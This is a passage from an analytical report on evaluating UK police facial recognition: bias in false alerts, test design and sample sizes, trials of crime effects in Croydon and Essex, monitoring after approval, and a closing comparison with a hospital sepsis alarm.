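Records from street deployments offer some evidence of a difference. Of the ten false alerts the Met counted between September 2024 and September 2025, eight involved Black people. The sample is very small, as the force stressed, but a result this lopsided can still be informative. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black. If the crowds had matched the city's population and everyone had faced the same risk of a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten involving Black people would be about four in a million. The Met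 deploys in places where the share is higher, but even if 40% of passers-by had been Black, the chance would be only about 1%.

This is strong evidence that Black passers-by were more likely to set off a false alert, but it doesn't prove that the software is the cause. A watchlist with many photographs of Black people would have the same effect. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly, argues that the Met uses the technology disproportionately against Black people and other ethnic minorities. The choice of streets and watchlists could produce that pattern even if the software made no mistakes, so testing error rates can't show whether this is true. To find out how much the software contributes to the false alerts, the Met could run the same footage against its own watchlist and then against a balanced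 list of the same length.

### The Police National Database

The same recruits helped the laboratory test retrospective search. The laboratory's 2025 study covers FaceVACS-DBScan, a product of the German company Cognitec that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory used clear photographs, including selfies and phone pictures, and a database of about 180,000 custody images. With no threshold set, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

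Adding a threshold revealed large differences in error between demographic groups. The false positive columns cover searches for people who were not in the database, and the other columns cover searches for people who were.

| Group | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | Correctly found at 0.8 | Correctly found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
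| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software found people from every group almost equally well, but it was far more likely to return a wrong person when the search was for a Black woman. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated wrong matches, but the software then missed 17% of Black men and only 1% of Asian men. An evaluator could therefore have called the software fair by measuring only missed matches at 0.8 or only wrong matches at 0.9.

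The National Physical Laboratory looked for differences between demographic groups at thresholds that produced enough errors to reveal them. It tested false positives for significance at 0.8, because the differences at 0.85 were too small to assess, and tested correct identifications at 0.9. Its 2026 report on Corsight also gives results at low thresholds, but its conclusion about the setting police use depends on three people.

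In a photo search, a false match does not directly affect the unknown person in the CCTV image. It affects the people in the database, who may become suspects because they look similar. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear at the top of the results if the people police searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested. Its percentages imply these counts for 1,000 searches in which the right person isn't in the database:

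| | No threshold | Threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that return somebody | 1,000 | 130 |
| Black women ranked first | 40 | 12 |
| White men ranked first | 470 | 38 |

The threshold cuts the number of white men wrongly ranked first by 92% and the number of Black women by 70%, and Black women's share of the wrong candidates rises from 4% to 9%. Someone who wants fewer innocent people drawn into investigations should prefer the threshold, even though it makes the proportions less equal. The laboratory adds that the demographics of the people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

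Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the Home Office had already tested the database's updated algorithm in 2022 and found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The update had also increased correct matches sevenfold, so improving average accuracy did not remove the gaps. The Home Office has bought a replacement, which it expected to bring into use in 2026.

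### A procedure for testing group differences

Before seeing any results, evaluators should decide which groups to compare, which gap matters and what limit to set for it. Otherwise they can pick whichever comparison supports the answer they want. For a live system that looks for suspects, the measure that matters will usually be the false alert rate of the worst-affected group. For one that looks for missing children, it may be the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for children.

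**2. Calculate how many people the test needs.** For a gap in TPIR, an approximate formula is

people per group = 2 × 7.84 × *s*² / *d*²,

where *d* is the smallest gap worth detecting and *s* is the standard deviation of individual people's rates. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 5% cut-off. In both of the laboratory's street tests, *s* was about 20 percentage points for most groups.

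| Smallest gap worth detecting | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 63 |
| 5 percentage points | 251 |
| 3 percentage points | 697 |

The laboratory's groups of 45 to 86 people were large enough to reliably detect gaps of around ten points, but not gaps of five.

For false alerts, the rule of three gives the smallest possible sample. To show that a group's rate is below 1 in 1,000, a force would need about 3,000 people from that group to walk past the cameras without triggering a false alert. A longer watchlist reduces the number of people needed. If the force normally uses 18,000 photographs and tests with 180,000, the equivalent limit is 1 in 100, and about 300 people are enough. This works only for products that follow the scaling rule.

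**3. Trials should test thresholds where errors occur, as well as the one in use.** Results at lower thresholds help to interpret a near-absence of errors at the threshold in use. In the Corsight test, the false alert rate for Black women roughly halved with each five-point increase in the threshold between 40 and 50. If it had kept falling at that pace, it would have been about 1.4% at 55 instead of the measured 0.83%. With a list of 18,000, that would be 0.14%, which is over the College's limit. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the overall rate fell faster at high thresholds, but it is another reason not to treat the lower figure as settled.

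**4. Evaluators should report an interval for each group's error rate.** A system should pass if the upper end of the worst-affected group's interval is within the limit, and fail if the lower end is above it. Otherwise, the test was too small to decide. If evaluators publish only whether a difference was significant, readers can't tell which of these three results applies.

Five false alerts for one person are much weaker evidence about a group than one false alert for each of five people. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of people affected as well as the number of alerts, and base their uncertainty intervals on the number of people. They should also check the photographs of anyone who repeatedly sets off false alerts, since a poor watchlist image may be responsible.

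**6. A force can repeat the false alert test with its own watchlist.** For products that use the same matching software for live and retrospective recognition, Mansfield suggests running photographs of consenting recruits from each group through a batch search of the planned watchlist and counting the false matches. This is cheap and needs no cameras or street closures, so a force could do it before a deployment and, if one group's rate is too high, remove poor photographs or raise the threshold.

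## Designing a trial that can show a benefit

A system can be accurate and still achieve little. The trial at London railway stations produced only one false alert, but Liang reported that it led to no arrests.

Even correct alerts don't always lead to a stop or an arrest. Essex Police reports on its website that 16 deployments produced 145 alerts, all of them correct. Officers stopped 118 people and arrested 44, fewer than one arrest for every three alerts. The force records "other disposals" for another 49. A stop without an arrest can still be useful, for example if officers check that a sex offender is obeying court conditions.

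### Which arrests are extra

Police forces usually cite arrests as the main benefit. In early 2024, eight deployments in Croydon, south London, led to 64. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, argued that the same number of officers would have made far fewer without the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. She may be right, but the count alone can't show it. An evaluator needs to know

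extra arrests = camera arrests × (1 − *s*) − *b*,

where *s* is the share of those people the police would have caught anyway, and *b* is the number of arrests the same officers would have made on other duties. Suppose the cameras lead to 173 arrests, the police would have caught 40% of those people anyway, and the officers would otherwise have made 60 arrests. The cameras then added about 44.

The share *s* probably differs a lot between types of case. Later arrests in Croydon included a woman wanted for more than 20 years for failing to appear in court over an assault, and a man wanted for a rape in November. Without the cameras, police very likely would not have caught the woman. They were presumably looking hard for the man and might soon have caught him anyway, though catching him even a week earlier could have protected somebody. Garbett argues that the Met's live recognition leads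 mainly to arrests for theft, not violent crime, so evaluators should also break down the total by offence.

To measure *s*, a force could put a random half of the eligible people on the live watchlist, leave the other half to ordinary policing, and compare how many people in each half it had arrested after a year. Anyone wanted for serious violence could stay on every list. Essex Police already leaves some people off by limiting its lists for less serious offences to the town where the cameras are.

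The Met is large enough to run such a trial. Its 962 arrests from live facial recognition in a year equal about 5.3 for every 100 people on a watchlist of 18,000. If ordinary policing catches 30% of listed people in a year, a trial with 9,000 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.9 percentage points, so it would probably show a benefit if at least 36% of the camera arrests were extra. To estimate *b*, the Met would also need a similar team of officers to work the same hours without cameras.

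### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at two sites in Croydon town centre. Staff monitored them remotely while officers made stops in the street. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, while the engineering institution IET gives 170. The Met said crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

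Crime might have fallen by that much without the cameras. A comparison area, which is a similar place without them, gives an estimate of what would have happened:

estimated effect = (1 + change in Croydon) / (1 + change in comparison area) − 1.

The invented comparison figures below show how much the answer depends on it.

| Crime in the comparison area | Estimated effect of the Croydon pilot |
|---|---|
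| Fell 15% | 5% increase |
| Fell 10.5% | None |
| Fell 5% | 6% reduction |
| Rose 3% | 13% reduction |

The comparison area should be another crime hotspot that the Met might equally have chosen, picked by the same rule. The force says it has sent its cameras to hotspots since the end of 2023, and a place chosen after an unusually bad year tends to improve the next year whatever the police do. Nottingham Trent University chose comparison areas in a similar way for police patrols in Leicestershire, using 36 months of earlier crime data to find the areas most like the ones with patrols.

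The Met may have been using facial recognition in Croydon during the earlier period too. It was using it there by early 2024, and Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026) dates the first trials to about three years before November 2026. If camera vans also visited during the winter of 2024–25, the 10.5% measures only the change from vans to cameras on lampposts, and the full effect of facial recognition could be larger.

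The cameras also came with police officers, whose presence may itself reduce crime. The Home Office's *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* evaluated a national programme of patrols and found no statistically significant effect on violence and robbery that year, after a 7% reduction the year before. Some of Croydon's fall could therefore be due to the extra officers. To separate the two effects, the Met would need a site with the same number of officers and no cameras.

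The Met had not released its full evaluation by June 2026. It told the civil liberties group Statewatch that the force's annual report, due "around October 2026", would include information on the project (*England*, 2026). Later press coverage does not appear to mention that report, but the Met may have published it without attracting attention.

By then the Met had decided to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Critics told Computer Weekly that the police were "rushing ahead" without regulation (*Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, 2026). The expansion could still produce better evidence than Croydon did if the Met listed more suitable sites than it could equip at once and randomly chose which got cameras first.

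### Cambridge's study of crime in Essex

Between January and June 2025, the Cambridge researchers who tested the accuracy of Essex's cameras also studied whether deployments affect crime. Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against the technology, reports that they found "no noticeable impact on crime during or after" deployment. Essex Police leaves the crime result out of its summary of the research. Neither account gives the study's design or the smallest effect it could have detected, so a reader can't tell whether the cameras had no effect or the study was too small to find one.

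A rough calculation shows why this matters. If crimes occur independently, the number needed in each of two equal periods, one with cameras and one without, is about

*n* = 2 × 7.84 / *r*²,

where *r* is the smallest fractional fall worth detecting. As before, 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Smallest fall in crime worth detecting | Crimes needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 20% | 390 |
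| 10% | 1,570 |
| 5% | 6,270 |

Real trials need more recorded crimes, because crimes come in clusters. Essex Police made 77 deployments up to 26 August 2025, or about 37 in an average six months. If the area around the cameras had ten recorded crimes on each of those 37 days, the total would be 370. A study comparing these with crimes on an equal number of ordinary days would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a fall the size of Croydon's. The true number of crimes may be quite different, but one-day deployments in town centres will rarely cover enough of them.

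A larger trial area includes more crimes, and the Home Office has advised some forces to enlarge the area in patrol trials. But a camera that covers a couple of metres of pavement may have no effect half a mile away, so a larger area can also dilute the measured effect.

A study that finds no effect can be informative if it is big enough. *Police Patrols and Crime* used GPS data from officers in Essex, where the force increased patrols in more than 6,000 small areas, a different set each week. The study found no statistically significant effect on crime, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out even fairly small effects.

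Police in the region have also run randomised experiments that assigned patrols to hotspots on some days and not others. One covered 20 hotspots in Essex, and another covered 21 larger ones in Bedfordshire (University of Cambridge, 2021). Matthew Bland, who co-wrote the Essex facial recognition report, analysed the Bedfordshire trial and found strong evidence that the effect of patrols builds up when officers patrol every day.

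A camera trial could copy this design by randomly choosing whether a site gets cameras and officers, officers alone, or neither. If effects build up or linger, the police should assign whole weeks instead of single days and leave gaps between them. They also have to keep to the schedule. Officers in Bedfordshire patrolled on only 68% of the assigned days, compared with 98% in Essex. If the police used cameras on only 68% of the assigned days, the average effect would shrink by about a third, and the trial would need more than twice as many crimes to detect it.

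### American cities that adopted or banned the technology

Studies in the US have compared whole cities. American police mostly use photo searches, so the results are weak evidence about live cameras.

Deutscher Präventionstag's *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) reproduces the abstract of the most favourable study, which covers 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crime after a city adopts the technology with the change over the same years in cities that haven't adopted it. They found that adoption reduced felony violence and homicide, especially in cities that adopted early, and did not increase racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

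But cities chose when to adopt facial recognition, and a police department that buys it may also be hiring analysts or installing cameras. The researchers checked that crime had been following similar trends before adoption, but this can't rule out other changes that came at the same time. Common versions of the method also give misleading results if the effect grows over the years, because they use early adopters as the comparison for later ones. The researchers think the benefits do grow, so it is worth checking how they dealt with this problem. Early adopters also did best, which is surprising because they started with much worse software.

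*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, reached a less favourable conclusion using 2016 data from 1,136 cities. After adjustment for measured differences between cities, police use of the technology was linked to higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the first study's finding on disparities covered only violent offences. With data from only one year, the second study can't show whether the disparity came before the technology.

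Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that police solved a significantly smaller share of crimes after full bans on the technology, with similar falls across races and sexes. Photo searches should affect the share of crimes solved more directly than any other outcome, so a change in it is better evidence of their usefulness than a change in the homicide rate. However, cities that ban the technology may also be changing their policing in other ways.

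*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, examined eight city bans on facial recognition in Massachusetts between June 2019 and December 2021, a period that includes the start of the pandemic. Most types of crime didn't change significantly after the bans, but property damage rose and vehicle theft fell. A thesis by Gao on Chicago, whose police adopted the technology in 2013, found the opposite for vehicle theft, which was lower with facial recognition, and no correlation for seven other types of crime.

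Chance could easily produce results like these. If facial recognition had no effect on any of eight types of crime, and the tests were independent, at least one test would still be significant at the 5% level about 34% of the time.

Secret use also makes the dates unreliable. According to Taliaferro, Boston said when it banned facial recognition that it had never used it, but documents obtained by the ACLU showed that its detectives had. If police use the technology before its official adoption or after a ban, the "with" and "without" periods become more alike, and a real effect looks smaller.

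### What to decide before the first deployment

Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li compared live trials held in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. They concluded that none had produced clear evidence of a real-world benefit, according to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*. London's Metropolitan Police said its trials were meant to find wanted people, but it also claimed, without evidence, that they deterred crime and reassured the public. In South Wales, the Cardiff researchers could not quantify any effect on crime prevention. The trial in Nice had only eight volunteers.

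They overstated one criticism when they said that the British trials could not measure misses, because the Met and the Cardiff researchers both ran seeded tests, which do measure them. The critics' main point still stands, because seeded tests don't measure benefit.

Most of these problems arise before the police switch on the cameras. The table gives an example of what a force could commit to in writing.

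| Decision | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do cameras and officers reduce robbery and theft more than officers alone? | The Met looked for wanted people, then claimed deterrence |
| Measure of success | A fall of at least 10% in recorded robbery and theft; otherwise the trial ends | British Transport Police extended a trial that had led to no arrests |
| Comparison | Lots decide which weeks each site gets cameras | Nobody can tell how much of Croydon's 10.5% fall the cameras caused |
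| Publication | The full report appears within three months, whatever the result | The Met announced its West End expansion before releasing the Croydon evaluation |

Yeung and Li argue that evidence of effectiveness "must pass an exceptionally high threshold" because live facial recognition intrudes on so many people's rights. Police have already tested ordinary foot patrols in randomised trials, so asking for one here would not be unusual, even if they rarely have to meet such a standard for other tactics.

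The Met replied that it had commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory because its early testing was limited. It also said that live recognition had led to more than 1,300 arrests since the start of 2024, and that 84% of people in a London survey supported using it for purposes such as finding serious offenders. South Wales Police also cited the laboratory's independent testing. These replies don't answer the criticism, because the laboratory measured accuracy and fairness, and neither the arrest total nor public support shows how many arrests would not have happened without the technology.

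### Who controls the evaluation

Whoever commissions an evaluation usually chooses its question, and may also control access to the system and when the results come out.

| Evaluation | Commissioned or funded by | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fussey and Murray, London | A public research council | Control room, briefings and officers, with the Met's permission | The researchers published it after showing the Met a draft |
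| Cambridge, Essex | Essex Police, with the Home Office and the police chiefs' council | The force's working camera vans | On the force's website in March 2026, at least three months after the force received it |
| National Physical Laboratory, Corsight test | National police bodies | Street footage collected for the Met | March 2026; extracts need the laboratory's approval |
| Croydon pilot | The Met, which evaluated itself | Complete | Headline figures only, as of June 2026 |

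Although the police funded the study, the Cambridge team reported that the system missed half of the people on the watchlist and found Black people more often than others. Because of the funding, Essex Police had the results long before the public did. The force's ethics committee discussed the bias finding on 20 November 2025, according to ecda. Essex Police had paused its deployments after receiving the study, but the public learned of the pause only the following March, from an audit by the data protection regulator, as Biometric Update reported.

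Fussey and Murray didn't depend on the Met for money, but they needed its permission to watch its operators. Researchers in that position may worry that they will lose future access if they publish a critical report. Their report didn't end Fussey's work with the police, since Essex Police (2026) lists an independent review by him among its evidence.

A contract can remove much of the commissioner's control. It should let the evaluators publish their findings by a fixed date, whatever those findings are, and give the force a few weeks to correct factual errors but no veto. The evaluators should also publish the draft the force first saw. Essex Police's website carries version 6 of the Cambridge report. Revisions are normal, but readers should be able to see what changed after the force first read the report.

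## Monitoring the system after approval

An accuracy figure applies to one version of the software, at one threshold, with one watchlist, in one kind of place. Police change all of these after approving a system, often for good reasons. Essex Police changed its software, image settings and watchlist rules around a pause of about seven months, and it has published enough information to show how those changes affected the evidence it had used to approve the system.

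### Why Essex Police stopped and restarted

Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024, using Corsight's software at a threshold of 55. The force's first false alert came that October. Jennings traces it to a thumbnail that someone had uploaded instead of the original photograph, and reports that the force and Corsight reconfigured the software to reject such images.

In August 2025 the force recorded three more false alerts in nine days.

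| Date | Watchlist photograph | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | A 1.9 kB file that the system should have rejected | Not given |
| 23 August | A 9 kB file, which the force considered reasonable quality | 55.19 |
| 26 August | A 216 kB file showing a missing child from the side | 75.46 |

The alert on 18 August suggests that the earlier fix had failed without anyone noticing. Staff could have checked the fix in minutes by trying to upload a thumbnail. The alert on 26 August is harder to prevent. The National Physical Laboratory saw no false alert above 61 in about 4,000 walks, so no sensible threshold would have stopped one that scored 75. Essex Police tells the public that poor-quality images caused all four false alerts and that the system now rejects them. But its new rule rejects only watchlist faces narrower than 100 pixels, so a sharp side view could pass.

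The force stopped deployments on 26 August. Jennings attributes the pause to the three false alerts, while the force, in its later account of its testing, cites the Cambridge finding that the system recognised Black people more often than others. Biometric Update attributed the pause to an audit by the data protection regulator, but that audit took place in November. Both of the force's reasons could be true, because it probably had the Cambridge report by late August. Its ethics committee discussed the Cambridge and laboratory results on 20 November, and the force had received the laboratory's report three months after the Cambridge one.

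The reason determines what the force had to fix. Rejecting bad photographs may be enough to deal with the false alerts, but the force needed a change to the software or the threshold to deal with the difference between groups, and then a new test to show that the change had worked.

Corsight changed the algorithm and told Essex Police that this had reduced the difference. The force received conflicting advice on whether to lower the threshold, and kept it at 55 when it resumed using the system in April 2026. It said it was confident this setting was equitable, citing the two studies, the police chief scientific adviser's interpretation, its own past outcomes and the supplier's work.

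Critics were not persuaded. In Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the episode a "fiasco" and said that untested or potentially biased surveillance had no place on the streets. Big Brother Watch added that it had warned the force almost a year earlier, and that 2.5 million people had since had their faces scanned. The force counts scans, so the number of people is smaller. "Untested" was fair for the first six months of deployments, when no independent team had tested the system in the street. By 2026 two teams had tested Corsight's software, so the better objection was that their results might not apply to the version used in the police vans.

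### Which version each test covered

| Test or use | Software | Threshold | Watchlist | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2022 | Corsight_003 | Set to give white men a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 | None, one-to-one comparisons | Stored photographs |
| Essex acceptance test, July 2024 | Version not given | 45 | Not given | Police officers as subjects |
| Cambridge, February 2025 | Software on the Essex vans, version not given | Several, including 55 | Not given | Chelmsford |
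| National Physical Laboratory, published March 2026 | Apollo 4 | 35 and above | 180,000, scaled down | Street footage from 2022 |
| In use since April 2026 | Version not given | 55 | About 2,200 | Essex towns |

The force's website says the two studies cover the algorithm "currently used by Essex Police", but Cambridge tested the vans before Corsight changed the algorithm. If the vans now use the changed version, the Cambridge study tested the older one. Otherwise, the force restarted without the improvement it had asked for. Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, which suggests that it also tested the older version, but the public documents don't confirm it. The force could resolve this by publishing the version numbers.

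A new algorithm can give the same two faces a different score, so the system can change even if the threshold stays at 55. A smaller gap between groups isn't necessarily an improvement either. Corsight could have narrowed it by finding more white suspects or fewer Black ones, and the force has not published a TPIR for the new version.

Before the pause, the system raised about one alert for every 7,300 faces. In the first 22 deployments after the restart, it raised one for every 2,040, a rise far too large to be chance. The new algorithm may be finding more of the people on the list, or the force may be choosing better places and watchlists. The system may also be counting fewer faces, because the minimum width for a face has risen from 50 pixels to 60. The average number of faces per deployment fell from 34,000 to 16,000, while alerts rose from about five to eight.

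### Changes that call for a new test

Not every change needs another street test with hundreds of actors. The table matches common changes to the smallest test likely to be adequate.

| Change | What it can affect | Smallest useful test |
|---|---|---|
| New algorithm version | Every error rate, and the meaning of the threshold | Run old and new versions on the same footage, then a short seeded test |
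| Different threshold | TPIR, FPIR and gaps between groups | Reuse an earlier test of the same version, if it logged scores low enough |
| Longer watchlist, or a different mix of people | FPIR, and who is wrongly flagged | Search the new list for recruits who aren't on it |
| New source of photographs | TPIR and FPIR | A seeded test that enrols photographs of that kind |
| New cameras, lenses, computers or minimum face size | Mainly TPIR | A short seeded test with the new equipment |
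| New kind of site, or a new season | Mainly TPIR | A seeded test there |
| New rules or training for operators | Wrong stops and wrong overrides | Known wrong matches inserted among real alerts |

Essex Police (2026) made a change of this kind in the procedure it issued on 2 April, which allows medium-risk missing people onto watchlists. Previously, missing people had to be at higher risk. Their photographs often come from their families, so they vary more in age and pose than custody pictures, and one of them caused the false alert that scored 75. The procedure requires an image quality check, but the automatic part of that check counts pixels and does not assess the photograph's age or the person's pose.

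It also lets the officer who authorises a deployment lower the threshold if the intelligence justifies it and the officer gives written reasons. The officer should first check the error rates at the lower setting, including those for the worst-affected group. Another passage advises that facial recognition typically needs at least 100 pixels between the eyes, although the supplier should confirm this for its product. If the 60-pixel minimum refers to the width of a face, the eyes could be fewer than 30 pixels apart. Evaluators should ask Corsight which figure applies.

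Comparing two versions on the same footage is cheap, and it can detect smaller changes than two separate tests could. Let *b* be the number of people whom only the new version recognises, and *c* the number whom only the old one does. If each person walks once, the difference is statistically significant when

(*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

is above about 2 or below −2. Suppose 200 people walk past, the old version recognises 100 and the new one 116, with *b* = 24 and *c* = 8. The result is 16 / √32 ≈ 2.8, which is clear evidence of an improvement. If the same totals came from two separate groups of 200 people, the equivalent figure would be only 1.6.

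### What a clean record proves

Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces in those 22 deployments and reported no false alerts. The 95% upper bound on the false alert rate, by the rule of three, is 3 / 353,000, or about 1 in 118,000. That is a good result, but it holds only if the force correctly identified every false alert.

Officers stopped people after 143 of the 173 alerts. The force counted the other 30 alerts as correct, although officers had not confirmed those people's identities through a stop. The force's website also lists one "incorrect intervention" for a deployment with no recorded incorrect alerts. This may be a typing error, officers may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, or a false alert may have been entered in the wrong column.

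| Assumption | False alerts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The force's count is right | 0 | 1 in 118,000 |
| The "incorrect intervention" followed a false alert | 1 | 1 in 74,000 |
| All 30 alerts without a stop were false | 30 | 1 in 8,700 |

The last row is very unlikely, but the records can't rule it out.

The clean record also doesn't show that the changes worked. Before the pause, the force had four false alerts in 2,586,230 faces. At that rate, 353,000 faces would produce an average of 0.55 false alerts, and the chance of none would be e^−0.55, or about 58%, so the system would probably have had no false alerts even without the changes. To show that the rate is now below the old average, the force would need about 1.9 million faces without a false alert, or roughly 120 deployments at the current number of faces per deployment.

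Like any deployment record, this one contains no information about misses.

### The limit of one false alert in 1,000 faces

The College of Policing published its limit in March 2022, writing that "operational experience to date" suggested a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios. The limit therefore reflects what systems could achieve at the time. The College does not argue that this many mistakes is acceptable to the public, and it leaves the senior officer responsible for the system to decide how many false alerts are acceptable. Essex Police has adopted 0.1% as its own limit, calling it a proportionate balance between finding people and inconveniencing others.

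The limit is now too loose to detect a failure. It would have allowed Essex 353 false alerts since the restart, but the system raised only 173 alerts in total, so the force would have met the limit even if every alert had been wrong.

The guidance sets no minimum TPIR, so a system that missed everyone would also meet the limit. The College tells forces to measure the TPIR with seeded tests and report it to the senior officer. But it warns forces and suppliers not to focus too closely on maximising the figure, because false alerts may become unmanageable. That advice was sensible when false alerts were common, but Essex has hardly any, so it has more to learn from measuring misses.

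### What the regulator's audits covered

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published audits of South Wales and Gwent police in 2025, and of Essex and Leicestershire in March 2026. According to Biometric Update, the Essex audit focused on data protection. It rated the force's level of assurance "reasonable" for live recognition and "high" for retrospective search. Leicestershire, which has never used live recognition, was rated "reasonable" for retrospective search, and the ICO advised it to train its data protection staff and document its use of the national database.

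These ratings describe how well a force manages personal data. The ICO does not appear to have measured error rates itself, so a good rating is not evidence that the software finds the right people. Essex's cameras were switched off over concerns about accuracy and bias when the force received its "reasonable" rating. The auditors noted that the force had identified those risks and reported them to its internal boards, which is what a data protection audit should check. They also told it to reduce the risks before resuming.

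The ICO wants police forces to test for bias themselves. In Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026), it warned that without routine testing "there is a real risk of unfairness". According to Wilding and Booth, the Cambridge researchers also concluded that their findings on fairness required continued monitoring.

### How police responded to bias in the national database

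Monitoring is useful only if police act on what they find. Liberty Investigates and the Guardian reported that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the search software for the Police National Database was biased. Raising the threshold greatly reduced the bias, but the chiefs reversed the change the following month, after forces complained that the share of searches producing possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%.

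Such a large drop is surprising because, in the laboratory's test, the same software found between 83% and 99% of the people in each group, using clear photographs and a strict threshold of 0.9. Unless the police chose an even stricter threshold, there are two likely explanations. Most of the lost leads may have been wrong, so that the higher threshold was an improvement. Alternatively, real crime images may score far lower than the laboratory's photographs, which would mean that the police lost many good leads and that the laboratory's results are a poor guide to real searches.

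Police could have found out by following a few hundred of the lost leads to the end of their investigations. They could also have kept the lower threshold and required a second examiner for any match that scored between the two thresholds. This would have preserved the leads and added a check where the software was least reliable.

The public learned of the bias more than a year later. The Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025), published on 4 December, contains the laboratory's report on the current software and another on the IDEMIA algorithm intended for a new national service. Testing the replacement before it is used is a clear improvement.

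In the meantime, police have relied on people to catch the software's mistakes. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that this safeguard was uneven, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, and some acted without enough corroboration. Users had searched with images that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database could be falsely matched.

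### A monitoring plan

Police chiefs had to choose between accepting bias and losing leads while forces were complaining. Such decisions will be easier if a force agrees on its limits, and on who enforces them, before anything goes wrong.

Essex Police already requires operators to log every alert, commanders to evaluate every deployment, and staff to review outcomes every quarter. For each deployment, the log should also record the software version, the threshold, the minimum face sizes and the sources of the watchlist photographs. Before the cameras go live, staff should try to enrol a thumbnail and a side view to confirm that the system rejects them. Once a quarter, they should replay one deployment at a lower threshold to look for people the system missed. The usual deletion rules need not prevent this replay, because the April procedure allows the force to keep data for evaluation if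 it documents the reasons.

Seeded tests can be small if they are frequent. If five members of staff, different ones each time, had walked past the cameras once at each of the 22 deployments since the restart, the force would have 110 walks and a margin of error of at most nine percentage points. That is enough to tell whether the vans find about 51% of people or about 89%, a question that two large studies left open. Staff are not a representative sample and may look at the cameras, so the force also needs a larger test with outside recruits after every new algorithm version, or about once a year if there is no new version. The ecda minutes show that in November 2025 its ethics committee recommended a plan for regular testing.

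The limit on false alerts should depend on the system's own record. In the table, the assumed normal rate is one false alert per 650,000 faces, roughly the Essex average before the pause, and each block contains 300,000 faces.

| False alerts that trigger action | Chance of a needless trigger | Chance of a trigger if the rate rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 2 | 8% | 94% |
| 3 | 1% | 84% |

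A reasonable rule would be to investigate every false alert, review the settings after two in a block, and pause the system immediately after three. Under the College's limit, the force could continue until it had 300 false alerts.

The force also needs a minimum TPIR, and should pause the system if the whole confidence interval falls below it. Pausing for low TPIR protects the public less directly than pausing for false alerts, but scanning thousands of faces is hard to justify if the system misses most of the people it is meant to find. Someone outside the team that runs the cameras should decide when to restart, after seeing test results for the changed system.

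The force should publish each pause when it begins, with the reason, the changes and the new test results. Someone should also check the published figures against the deployment records. The Essex website reports four false alerts among "more than 108,000" faces, but Jennings counts 2.59 million faces. The website also equates a risk of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one in 57,000, which is about 0.002%. Four false alerts among 108,000 faces would be one in 27,000, about twice the maximum rate given on the same page.

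## Applying these checks to other AI systems

Hospitals buy prediction software much as police forces buy facial recognition, with an accuracy figure from the supplier and little chance to see how the product works. The best-documented case is a sepsis alarm from Epic, whose electronic records system many American hospitals use. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic's software scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

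### A hospital alarm and its supplier's figure

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis software. The AUC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the software on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

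In Michigan, the software raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It caught the other 843, so 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. Doctors had presumably already acted in the rest of the 843 cases, so those alerts were much like arrests that police would have made without the cameras.

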